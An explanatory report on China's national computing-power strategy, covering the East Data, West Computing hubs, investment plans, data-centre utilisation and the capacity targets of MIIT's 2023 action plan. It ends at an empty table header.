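# China's state strategy on computing power

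## What the Chinese state means by computing power and why it calls it an asset

Computing power (suanli, 算力) is the official Chinese term for the capacity of data centres to process data and output results. The Chinese government treats that capacity as national infrastructure. Central planners choose the regions for large data centres, ministries set targets for total capacity, and state companies build many of the server halls and the lines between them. In 2026 the Communist Party leadership listed computing power as one of six national networks, alongside water and the power grid. American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, in force since October 2022, have given the government another aim, to run the data centres on Chinese hardware.

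### A narrow meaning and a wide one

The working definition comes from the glossary of MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). MIIT is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and five other bodies issued the plan with it: the cyberspace, education and health authorities, the central bank, and the commission that owns the largest state companies. They define computing power as the ability of a data-centre server to process data and output the result, and they give a formula:

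$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{general}} + C_{\text{intelligent}} + C_{\text{super}}$$

General-purpose computing is the work ordinary server processors do, such as running websites and databases. Intelligent computing uses graphics processors and other specialised chips to train and run AI models. Supercomputing handles large scientific calculations. All three are measured in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is one quintillion (10^18) floating-point operations per second, and each operation is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. MIIT equates 1 EFLOPS with 500,000 mainstream server processors, or 2 million notebook computers. Because the formula simply adds the three kinds together, a province can raise its total with any of them, although ordinary processors are of little use to an AI company.

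The same plan opens with a wider meaning, describing computing power as a "new productive force" (新型生产力) that combines computing with network carrying capacity and data storage. The glossary lists separate measures for storage (exabytes) and networks (bandwidth and delay, among others), so a figure in EFLOPS cannot express computing power in this wide sense. Official capacity totals use the narrow sense, but promises about what computing power will do for the economy tend to rely on the wide one, because a hospital, for example, gets little use from a fast chip if the connection to it is slow.

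### Who does what

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, coordinates investment. In June it was preparing guidelines to break the targets for each network into annual tasks, according to Gov.cn's *A 1-Minute Guide to China's "Six Networks"* (2026). The National Data Administration (NDA), which opened in October 2023, sits under the NDRC. According to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), the NDA concentrates on East Data, West Computing, the project to process data from the populous east in data centres further inland, and on a platform to monitor and allocate computing power nationwide. MIIT regulates the telecoms and electronics industries and sets their technical goals. One goal, reported in Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*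 (2026), is for city networks that reach a data centre within a millisecond to have more than 75 percent coverage by 2028.

State companies build much of China's computing infrastructure. People's Daily reported that China Mobile's subsidiary in Hubei province alone has 27 municipal data centres and 42 computing nodes in operation or under construction. In February 2026 Zhang Yuzhuo, who heads the commission that owns the central state companies, told them to act as key providers of intelligent computing infrastructure, according to China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

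Local governments add subsidies. Lian (2026) reports that Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year, including 50 million for "computing vouchers", and has created a 3 billion yuan industry fund. Private firms also invest, and they run much of the commercial cloud. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), sees a deliberate effort to move organisations from their own scattered servers to large platforms such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Schaefer cites cloud use rates of about 28 percent in China and roughly 60 percent in the United States.

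The main steps since 2021 run as follows:

- **2021.** The government publishes its 14th Five-Year Plan, in which digital infrastructure is one modernisation priority among many. Planners approve Qingyang, in the north-western province of Gansu, as one of eight hubs for data-centre construction.
- **February 2022.** The government launches East Data, West Computing.
- **October 2023.** MIIT and its five partners issue the action plan.
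- **March 2026.** The government publishes the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030.
- **April 2026.** The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, lists the computing network among six infrastructure networks.
- **June 2026.** MIIT issues its guidelines on AI and communications. The National Energy Administration releases the first national energy plan to contain the term "computing power", a milestone noted in Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China's new-energy plan*.
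- **October 2026.** Reporting on new central guidelines for "new quality productive forces", Xiong (2026), in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*, lists a national computing network among the projects they cover.

### The official language

State media explain the policy by comparing computing power to water and electricity. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) says computing power is to the digital age what water conservancy was to farming and electricity to industry. Guiyang Daily's feature *织就算力一张网* ("Weaving Computing Power into One Network", 2026) describes computing power as having risen from a supporting facility for one industry to infrastructure as important as water and power. Gao Wen, who directs the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told the paper that using computing power should be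 as convenient as using electricity.

The comparison with electricity is reasonable as a claim about breadth of use, since every industry uses electricity and few firms own a power station. But the two networks work differently, as People's Daily acknowledges. A power grid carries electricity to the user, whereas a computing network carries the user's data and tasks to a machine. Units of electricity are also interchangeable, while computing tasks need particular kinds of chip and differ in how long they can wait. Remote surgery cannot tolerate delay, but film rendering can be queued. Adding computing capacity somewhere in the country therefore does not guarantee supply to a given customer, though adding power capacity comes closer to doing so.

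The other stock phrase, "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), is the party's name for growth that comes from technology and efficiency rather than from more labour and capital. It differs by one character from the wording of the 2023 plan. In the Marxist vocabulary of Chinese officials, productive forces are the labour, tools and materials a society uses to produce things, so a data centre belongs in the same class as a machine tool. Officials regard computing power as an asset in the sense that they expect it to raise output elsewhere.

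The 15th Five-Year Plan covers computing power in two chapters. In the infrastructure chapter, the government commits to building "a nationwide integrated computing network" through East Data, West Computing (English translation by Euclera). The more detailed passage is in Chapter 12 and begins 统筹布局、有序建设算力设施 (plan the layout of computing facilities as a whole and build them in an orderly way), in the Chinese text printed by Hubei Daily (2026). The planners also promise feasibility studies for very large AI clusters, market-based construction and operation, government purchases of computing services, and lower costs for small firms. Near the end, they commit to an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software.

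The April decision is much shorter. The Politburo met on 28 April 2026 under Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, and the original account is Xinhua's *中共中央政治局召开会议 分析研究当前经济形势和经济工作* (2026). In one sentence, the Politburo called for stronger planning and construction of networks for water, electricity, computing power (算力网), communications, underground city pipes and logistics. In the next, it called for major projects to start where conditions are ripe. The account gives no budget or capacity target and does not use the label "six networks". A month later, Trivium China's *State media touts new "six networks" infrastructure framing* (2026) treated the label as a new name for Beijing's investment priorities, and by July the State Council, China's cabinet, was using it.

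The sentence appears in the paragraph on domestic demand, just after the promotion of consumption. The paragraph after it covers AI policy, and an earlier one covers technological self-reliance.

### Growth at home

Officials make two arguments that computing power supports growth, and each needs different evidence. The demand-side argument is that construction creates jobs and demand for cable, concrete and servers now, whatever the machines do later. The supply-side argument is that cheap computing should make factories, banks and hospitals more productive for years.

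The Politburo's sentence concerns the demand side of the economy. So do the reasons Premier Li Qiang's cabinet gave on 20 July 2026 for pressing ahead with the six networks and with services, which were to steady investment, increase consumption and improve livelihoods (Xinhua, 2026). The cabinet also told officials to balance building with use and to pay more attention to management, which suggests some worry about facilities without customers.

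Computing is probably a small part of this stimulus. The NDRC expects investment in the six networks to exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026 alone, according to Guiyang Daily's *关键落子 筑牢高质量发展"压舱石"* (2026). Global Times relayed a Bloomberg report of a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years. Spread evenly, that is 400 billion yuan a year, or less than 6 percent of the 7 trillion, though the two totals may not cover the same kinds of spending.

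The case therefore has to rest more on supply-side arguments. The 2023 plan has a programme for each of six fields, under headings such as "Compute + Finance" and "Compute + Healthcare". Guiyang Daily and other outlets cite token use as evidence of demand. Tokens are the small fragments of text or other data that an AI model processes. Daily use in China passed 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, more than 1,000 times the level two years before. Token counts are a better guide to activity than to economic value, because a model that writes longer answers uses more tokens whether or not the answers are better.

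### Selling tokens abroad

In 2026 officials extended the growth argument to exports. In a "token export", a customer abroad sends requests to an AI service in China and pays by the number of tokens processed. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) presents this as a new form of services trade, featured at that year's national trade fair for services. Local governments have taken up the idea. For example, Chongqing's municipal government backs low-cost "token factories" at a shared base in Xinjiang, in the far west, in its plan for an energy and computing hub, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026).

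Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, Xinhua reports. A remote region cannot ship its wind power overseas, but it can use the power to run AI models and sell the output.

There is little evidence that this trade is already large. Xinhua's main figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Its data show that by early August Chinese models had led for 15 weeks in call volume on platforms that mainly serve overseas users. But call volume does not measure revenue. Many Chinese models are also open for anyone to download, so a company in Singapore or Texas can run one on its own servers, and its requests then earn nothing for a Chinese data centre.

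### What a yuan of investment returns

Official commentary often attaches a multiplier to infrastructure spending. *"六张网"何以成扩大内需发力点？* (Wang, 2026), an article on how the six networks should raise domestic demand, cites an unnamed institution's estimate that 1 trillion yuan of traditional infrastructure investment adds 0.7–0.9 trillion yuan to GDP directly and 2–2.6 trillion indirectly. Wang adds that computing and 5G will have a greater effect, but gives no figure. Guiyang Daily reports more modest figures for investment in general, with each yuan bringing 0.55 yuan of consumption and 0.44 yuan of labour income, but neither set of figures measures the return on a data centre.

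Wang does not explain the method. Economists usually derive such multipliers from input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A yuan spent on a data centre becomes wages and profit at the building firm, then at the cable maker, then at the copper smelter. Along that chain the domestic income cannot add up to more than the original yuan, and imports reduce it:

$$\text{domestic value added per yuan} = 1 - m$$

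Here *m* is the share of the yuan that ends up paying for imports at any stage. An indirect effect of 2 yuan or more must include something else, such as workers spending their new wages, or firms producing more because the infrastructure exists. The size of these additions depends on whether the workers would otherwise have been idle and whether anyone uses the finished facility. Imports matter a good deal for AI data centres, because chips are a large part of the cost and a yuan spent on an American processor adds little to Chinese GDP.

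The other common way to estimate the return on computing is statistical comparison. The 2023 plan calls for officials to keep publishing an index of China's computing, network and storage capacity. A plot of such an index against GDP will probably show that richer places score higher, but people may mistake the slope of the line for the return on computing.

This link does not show that computing power raises GDP. Rich provinces have more banks and internet companies, which buy more servers, so higher GDP can lead to more computing power. A third factor, such as a well-educated workforce, can raise both. Part of the link is also accounting, because building a data centre counts towards GDP that year, even if the servers then stand idle. A better test would compare inland hubs that planners chose for reasons other than local demand with similar areas they did not choose. Even this would miss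 gains to the eastern firms that send their work to the hubs.

### Security against foreign suppliers

The main term in the security argument is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independently controllable", meaning technology that a foreign government cannot withhold. The argument already appeared in a mild form in the 2023 plan, in which MIIT and its partners encouraged data-centre builders to use "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software. None of the plan's eight numerical indicators concerned the share of Chinese chips.

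At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for China to master high-end chips and basic software and to build an "autonomously controllable" AI system, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He mentioned computing infrastructure separately, alongside data resources and industrial upgrading. In February 2026 he described self-reliance in science and technology as the "key" to building a modern socialist country, according to China Daily's *Xi stresses role of sci-tech innovation* (2026). His emphasis is different when he addresses other countries. Associated Press' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that he told a Shanghai conference in July that countries should oppose "overstretching" national security in AI.

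Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, also writing for DigiChina, notes that Chinese planners drafted the 14th Five-Year Plan before the American export controls, and finds the 15th sharper and more driven by security. Schaefer argues that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering, so it is trying to get more work out of the chips China already has. On that reading, the national computing network is partly a response to scarcity, which fits poorly with the language of abundant supply. Growth and security also conflict over purchasing, because a firm that wants the most computing per yuan will buy the best chip on offer, wherever it comes from.

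### Regional development

The regional argument is that moving computing work inland should lower costs for eastern users and bring investment to poorer provinces. People's Daily reports that demand for computing is concentrated in the east, where land and power are expensive, while the west has plenty of both but few customers. Xiang Aibing, a researcher at an institute for macroeconomic research, told Wang that the six networks would promote coordinated regional development, in remarks that the news site Huanqiu also carried.

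Local officials take this as an invitation, and Xi has tried to qualify it. At a meeting in July 2025, he named AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles and asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?", according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The 15th Five-Year Plan reflects the same concern. Outside the hubs, it supports only "moderately expanding" capacity, in regions with suitable conditions and for uses that cannot tolerate delay. Schaefer reads the passage as a reassertion of central control after years in which local governments raced to build, often with little regard for demand. Hohhot, however, is inside a hub and has Beijing's approval to expand. Lian reports that its officials already call the city "China's cloud valley" and now want it to become the "world's computing valley".

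## East Data, West Computing: where data centres are built and how they are linked

When East Data, West Computing began in February 2022, about 80 percent of China's computing power was in the east and 70 percent of its renewable energy was in the west, according to Irene and Nick's *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk. An NDRC official said at the time that the east was running short of land and energy for large data centres, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West*. China already had national projects to move water north and to carry western electricity and gas east. In *More Than Meets the AI*, a study for the Estonian think tank ICDS, Hanso (2025) counts East Data, West Computing as the fourth such project, this one to move data.

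### Eight hubs and ten clusters

The NDRC announced four inland hubs in December 2021 and four more around the big population centres two months later, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China's economic planners launch four more national data center clusters*. A hub is a region, and a cluster is the area inside it where planners want the large data centres to go.

| Hub | Cluster | Location |
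|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | north-west of Beijing |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta | west of Shanghai |
| | Wuhu | near Nanjing |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | north of Guangzhou |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu | Chengdu |
| | Chongqing | Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | near Guiyang, in the south-west |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | near Hohhot |
| Gansu | Qingyang | remote north-west |
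| Ningxia | Zhongwei | remote north-west |

In December 2023 the NDRC, the NDA and three other bodies set a target for the hubs to receive more than 60 percent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). The NDRC's *Special Action Plan for Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centres* (2024) repeated the target and directed officials to steer new large data centres to the clusters first.

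CGTN (2026) reported that the hubs had more than 80 percent of China's intelligent computing (AI) capacity by the end of March 2026. This is not an exact measure of whether the target was met, because it covers existing as well as new AI capacity, while the target covered only new capacity, of every kind. It is also weak evidence of a move west, since a data centre an hour from Beijing can count towards it.

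Liu Liehong, who heads the NDA, said in August 2024 that direct investment in the hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan by the end of June, and that the total, including other investment this had drawn in, was over 200 billion yuan (Xinhua, *China invests over $6.1b in major computing hubs*, 2024). In 2022, the state broadcaster CCTV had predicted more than 400 billion yuan a year. Either the project attracted far less than expected or CCTV was counting more kinds of spending.

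### Which work can move

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the minimum delay for a request and its answer is

$$t = \frac{2d}{200}$$

where *d* is the length of the fibre in kilometres and *t* is in milliseconds. A data centre 2,000 km away therefore adds at least 20 ms, which happens to be the government's target for delay between the eastern and western hubs.

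Training an AI model can easily tolerate this delay. A large training run takes weeks, and engineers copy the data to the site beforehand. The chips exchange their results inside the building, and the finished model comes back as a file. Backups and archives can tolerate the delay too. Even a chatbot can be far from its users, because it takes seconds to write an answer and nobody notices another fiftieth of a second. High-frequency trading can't, because traders compete over much shorter times. Ordinary business software can also suffer. If a program in Shanghai makes 100 queries, one after another, to a database 2,000 km away, the user waits an extra two seconds. Splitting a training run between two distant cities is much harder than moving all of it to one of them, because chips working on the same model have to compare results constantly.

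Liu said in 2024 that the network generally met the 20 ms target. Huanqiu later gave 12.4 ms for the best-connected hub, Chengdu-Chongqing. Chongqing is more than 1,400 km from Beijing, so this figure must be either a one-way time or an average that includes nearer hubs. A project manager told Reuters (2025) that many data centres in the remote west still missed the target. Both accounts may be right, because a fast line between hubs does not guarantee a fast route from a particular server to a customer. Hanso found that data from Qingyang travels west to Lanzhou and then back through Xi'an before reaching the east.

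The price of the line can be a bigger obstacle than the delay. Hanso puts the rent for a private line of 1 gigabit per second at about 160,000 yuan a month, which can be 75 percent of the cost of a computing task. At that speed, sending a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data takes about 93 days and costs roughly half a million yuan. But China Securities Journal reported in June 2026 that line rents had dropped to 200,000–300,000 yuan a year, from what might once have been more than a million.

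### What cheap electricity is worth

The NDRC justified the project partly by saying that electricity can be 70 percent of a data centre's operating costs. Irene and Nick object, citing an estimate by their colleague Aqib Zakaria that electricity is only about 5 percent of the total cost of a 400 MW AI data centre over three years. The two figures are compatible because operating costs are only part of the total cost.

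A 400 MW site running at full load for three years uses

$$400\ \text{MW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{h} \times 3 \approx 10.5\ \text{TWh}$$

At Inner Mongolia's 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 3.7 billion yuan. If electricity is 70 percent of operating costs, then staff, repairs and other running costs come to another 1.6 billion. But the owner also has to buy the chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that enough Nvidia H200 systems to fill a site of this size would cost over $13.8 billion, or roughly 94 billion yuan. Electricity is then less than 4 percent of the 99 billion total, even before counting the building. The NDRC's 70 percent figure better fits an older data centre full of cheap servers and disks.

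Each 0.1 yuan off the price of a kilowatt-hour would save this site about 1 billion yuan over the three years. The chips cost about 86 million yuan a day over the same period, so the move west would wipe out that saving if it left them idle for 12 extra days.

The west's available power is a stronger argument for building there. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, and treats energy prices as secondary. If a coastal city cannot supply 400 MW soon, an inland site may be the better choice even if electricity costs the same there.

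Cold air also reduces the electricity needed for cooling. Xinhua reports that Inner Mongolia can use outside air to cool data centres for nearly ten months of the year. A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1 would mean no electricity went to cooling or other overheads. A 400 MW site has 267 MW for its computers at a PUE of 1.5 and 333 MW, a quarter more, at 1.2. The 2024 plan capped PUE at 1.2 for data-centre projects in the hubs.

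Liu reported PUE as low as 1.04 at new data centres, and Hanso cites an average of 1.2 across 246 "green" ones, but these are the best sites. Hanso puts the national average at 1.5 in 2021, and the 2024 plan aimed only to bring it below 1.5 by the end of 2025.

### The national computing network

By June 2026 China had more than 70 transmission channels linking the hubs with other key regions, according to Xinhua. The national computing network also needs software to find spare capacity and send work to it.

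Monitoring is the most advanced part. The Pengcheng Laboratory runs a test platform that shows where computing resources are and how heavily customers are using them. It covers all ten clusters and some places outside the hubs, which together account for about 72 percent of national intelligent computing capacity, according to Wang and Wu (2026), in *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*.

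Allocating computing power is harder. A national design for the network's regional and industry nodes gives each computing resource an identifier code. A customer states what a task needs, and the node searches the registered resources for a match, arranges the sale and sends the task. In its action plan for interconnecting computing power, MIIT aims to link the public resources of the leading companies by 2026 and nearly all public computing power by 2028.

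Chen Yili of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research institute, told a conference in 2025 that users would not need to worry about which chips did the work. This seems optimistic. Reuters' sources said that the mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips, each with its own software, made it difficult to build a single cloud service. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that matching tasks to machines was a very complex optimisation problem, partly because the distance between the data and the machine matters.

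There is some evidence that pooling helps, though it comes from a supplier describing its own network. An executive at a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon told Guiyang Daily that utilisation across the supercomputing network centred on Zhengzhou had risen from under 50 percent to full load after operators began to shift work between centres and away from peak hours.

Xinhua reports that the national marketplace has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, who offer more than 2,000 computing products. It does not give the volume of computing sold, which would be more informative. Some regions have made their own arrangements. Chongqing, for instance, plans to draw on its shared base in Xinjiang and wants 100 EFLOPS of AI capacity that it can allocate by 2027, under its energy and computing plan.

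The government also wants to plan data centres and power stations together. In May 2026 the NDRC, MIIT, the NDA and the National Energy Administration called for joint planning of the hubs and large renewable-energy bases in their *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026), as gmt8press' *Four departments* (2026) reported. A data centre can run training jobs when the wind is strong and postpone them when it drops, although expensive chips then stand idle. *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports that local clean power allows data centres in Qingyang to run on more than 90 percent renewable electricity. The 2024 plan's target was over 80 percent for new data centres in the hubs. Hanso warns that it is difficult to check whether a data centre's electricity is green.

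### The 2 trillion yuan plan

The five-year, 2 trillion yuan plan that Bloomberg reported on 9 June 2026 was a draft by the NDRC and other agencies. According to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the data centres, and the government aimed to connect them by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds. The total excluded spending by private companies such as Alibaba, and adding the power grid could raise it to at least 5 trillion yuan. The sources said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

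Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the sum to January 2025, when officials said new guidelines on data infrastructure would lead to about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. That was a forecast of total investment, a much weaker commitment than a state budget. Trivium also points out that the plan amounts to roughly $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to spend $760 billion in 2026.

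By early December 2026, the government did not appear to have publicly adopted the plan in the form Bloomberg described. Nine days after Bloomberg's report, an NDRC spokesperson said that market forces would play the decisive role in the network and that the NDRC would coordinate and give guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The nearest published plan came from MIIT in September. It projects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030, according to Ma's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). That plan covers the whole information and communications sector, so its total is not comparable with the one Bloomberg reported. The NDRC may still be working on its own version, or may have put parts of it into other documents.

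### Has computing moved west?

Irene and Nick argue that the westward shift is largely an illusion. Their main evidence is a 2025 CAICT ranking of provinces by data-centre capacity, in which the top ten were Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Only Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are in the west. They also note that only four of the eight hubs are remote, and suggest that a better slogan would have described the computing as 45 minutes outside the city.

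Recent construction partly supports them. Xinhua reports that Langfang, in Hebei, has 36 data centres about an hour's drive from Beijing. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Jiashan, a county on the edge of Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre. Skilled staff are another reason to build near the coast. Irene and Nick cite a 2021 survey in which north, east and south China had 87.5 percent of the country's data-centre workers.

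But the same ranking can support the opposite conclusion. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are small economies that could hardly have come ahead of Shanghai, Zhejiang and Beijing by serving local customers alone. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in Inner Mongolia by mid-2026, with investment of over 200 billion yuan. DeepSeek is among the companies that have chosen the region. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 data centres building by building and also found that policy and demand from AI companies were moving the industry inland.

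Some claims about data-centre capacity in Inner Mongolia are overstated. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on China's 500 AI computing centres, describes a tenfold expansion in Ulanqab, from 1.2 GW in 2025 to 12.5 GW in June 2026. But the 2025 figure covers data centres in operation, while the 2026 figure includes planned ones. Everlyn and colleagues put the capacity of all China's data centres at a little over 24 GW, so most of Ulanqab's total is probably still only planned.

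Inner Mongolia also offers companies cheap power and, unlike other western regions, closeness to a very large market. Its network delay to Beijing is at most 5 ms, according to Xinhua. Qingyang and Zhongwei are further from customers. Hanso credits the project with more capacity and better energy efficiency, but cites a Beijing industry association's finding that racks in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters were only 34–41 percent in use. Many western data centres were storing data rather than processing it, which led analysts to joke about "East Data, West Storage". Qingyang's capacity still doubled from 50 to 100 EFLOPS during 2025, according to figures from Hanso and from Hu and Ma.

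Data centre capacity has shifted to parts of the west, above all Inner Mongolia, but much of the new capacity is just outside the eastern cities. The official figure for the hubs combines capacity in both areas.

### How much of the capacity is in use

State media described one western AI data centre more than 20 km outside its city. Less than half of its racks were filled, its servers were less than 30 percent utilised, and it cost over 30 million yuan a year to run. Irene and Nick give this case a lot of weight, but it is a single site and the report dates from around the end of 2024.

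National estimates of utilisation are also low. According to Huxiu, CAICT found that China's AI computing centres had about 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025 (a card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour) and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. Inspur, a server maker, estimates average utilisation at about 30 percent, and four sources gave Reuters a range of 20–30 percent in 2025.

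It is tempting to conclude that about 70 percent of the chips are idle, and Huxiu does so, but the estimates do not all measure idleness. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud explains the 30 percent figure as the product of two numbers:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

The 0.5 is how fully loaded the chips are, and the 0.6 is how fast they run compared with their rated speed. On these numbers, about half the capacity has no work. Another 20 percent of capacity is lost because busy chips run below their rated speed, which happens to some extent in every data centre. A JPMorgan report says that up to 80 percent of Chinese data centres may be idle but, as another Huxiu article points out, that figure mixes AI centres with ordinary data centres.

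Computing power can be scarce even when average utilisation is low. According to Huxiu, Alibaba's chief executive says that hardly any cards in the company's cloud are idle, and the leading computing platforms reach 90–95 percent utilisation. Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that customers are competing for advanced capacity while lower-grade machines are underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. In November 2026 Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai network executive, said that besides the mismatch between regions, capacity runs short at peak hours and sits idle at other times (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026). The national computing network could help with scheduling and distance, but it cannot make older chips perform like newer ones.

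### Overbuilding, debt and the limits on local projects

The central government's 2021 plan, which created the hubs, warned against everyone rushing to build at once. But local officials have had good reasons to build anyway. Huxiu argues that their superiors judge them on investment and on the racks and PFLOPS installed, while companies look at card-hours, rack occupancy and the cost of running AI models. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Most of the 12.4 billion invested in the first part of 2025 went to Xinjiang, which is not one of the eight hubs.

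Irene and Nick fear that poorer provinces will be left with the debt. Guizhou is the obvious example because it has heavy debts and some of China's largest data centres, as TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* also notes. The risk is plausible because an empty data centre still has running costs and its chips lose value quickly. But Irene and Nick do not show how much local governments have borrowed for data centres, and Guizhou was deep in debt from roads and bridges before the AI boom.

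Beijing has tightened the rules in stages. The 2024 plan barred cities, in principle, from planning new clusters or large data centres if the racks in their existing ones were less than half full. In 2025 the NDRC began a national review, increased scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects, Reuters reported. The NDRC also wanted developers to show a purchase agreement and a minimum level of utilisation. Zhongwei now gives builders incentives only once they have found clients and installed equipment, according to Hanso.

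These measures probably stopped some weak projects. Reuters counted more than 100 cancellations in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023, though some local governments may have cancelled projects because they lost confidence in the returns. The measures have not ended the rush to build. Chen reports that in July 2026 officials in Dongguan announced a 100 billion yuan data and computing park on a barren island off the town of Shatian.

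## The 2023 action plan: capacity targets and what the figures count

MIIT's action plan of October 2023 set national capacity targets for the years of the building rush. It required China's total computing power to pass 300 EFLOPS by the end of 2025. In August 2023 MIIT had put the total at 197 EFLOPS, second in the world, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan for computing power infrastructure development* (2023). Meeting the target required growth of about 18 percent a year.

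| Target | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power (EFLOPS) | 220 | 260 | 300 |
| Intelligent computing, share of total | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Intelligent computing, implied (EFLOPS) | 55 | 78 | 105 |
| Intelligent computing centres | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Total storage (EB) | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,800 |
| Advanced storage, share of total | 25% | 28% | 30% |
| Key sites with optical transport network coverage | 50% | 65% | 80% |
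| Networks using newer routing methods | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Hub data centres meeting the delay standard | 65% | 75% | 80% |

The implied row is the product of the two rows above it. The "key sites" include government offices, banks, universities and large hospitals. The delay standard allows 1.5 times the theoretical minimum, so a route whose round trip would take 10 ms at light speed may take 15 ms. MIIT also set fixed limits of 5 ms between important facilities in a hub and 1 ms between those in a city.

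### How the plan was supposed to work

The plan has no budget of its own. MIIT and its partners encouraged local governments to write their own versions, and Shenzhen published one within two months. The city aimed for 500,000 standard racks by 2025 and set separate capacity targets for each of the three kinds of computing, according to Shenzhen Daily's *City sets target to take lead in computing power* (2023).

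The ministries named state investment funds, bank credit and green bonds as sources of funding. They also encouraged infrastructure investment trusts, which let the owner of a finished data centre sell shares in its future income and put the proceeds into the next one. These trusts suit data centres with paying tenants much better than those without.

The government also used open competitions, in which it lists technologies it wants and invites companies and institutes to deliver them. MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) launched a round covering 22 technologies to develop by 2026, including software for managing AI chips, faster links between data centres and new cooling methods.

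The main restraint on building was a rule requiring officials to demand a stronger justification for new projects in areas where less than half the rack space was filled. Officials could still approve these projects, and the rule did not cover whether the installed servers were being used. National rack occupancy was 71.4 percent in June 2026, according to ITHome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). The English text of People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) calls the same figure a "utilization rate", which makes it appear to contradict the much lower estimates of chip utilisation, although it measures how much rack space is filled rather than how much the chips are used.

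The ministries wanted "independently controllable" Chinese solutions to form "gradually" and proposed pilot tests of Chinese processors, AI chips, operating systems and storage. They set no quota or deadline for using them, so builders who preferred Nvidia chips could keep buying them.

### Results against targets

Storage is the easiest target to check because its unit, the exabyte, doesn't change from year to year. MIIT reported more than 1,680 EB of storage in June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). A year later the total was 2,021 EB, of which 32 percent was advanced storage, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). China had therefore passed both storage targets by mid-2026, and probably did so by the 2025 deadline or soon after.

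The target of 50 intelligent computing centres set no minimum size, so a small facility could count. Officials now prefer to count clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips. China had 42 of these at the end of 2025 and 52 by June 2026, according to TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026).

The results for computing power itself seem almost too good. Officials reported 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing, about 15 times the 105 EFLOPS the plan implied for 2025.

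| Date | EFLOPS | What it covers | Source of the figure | Precision label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
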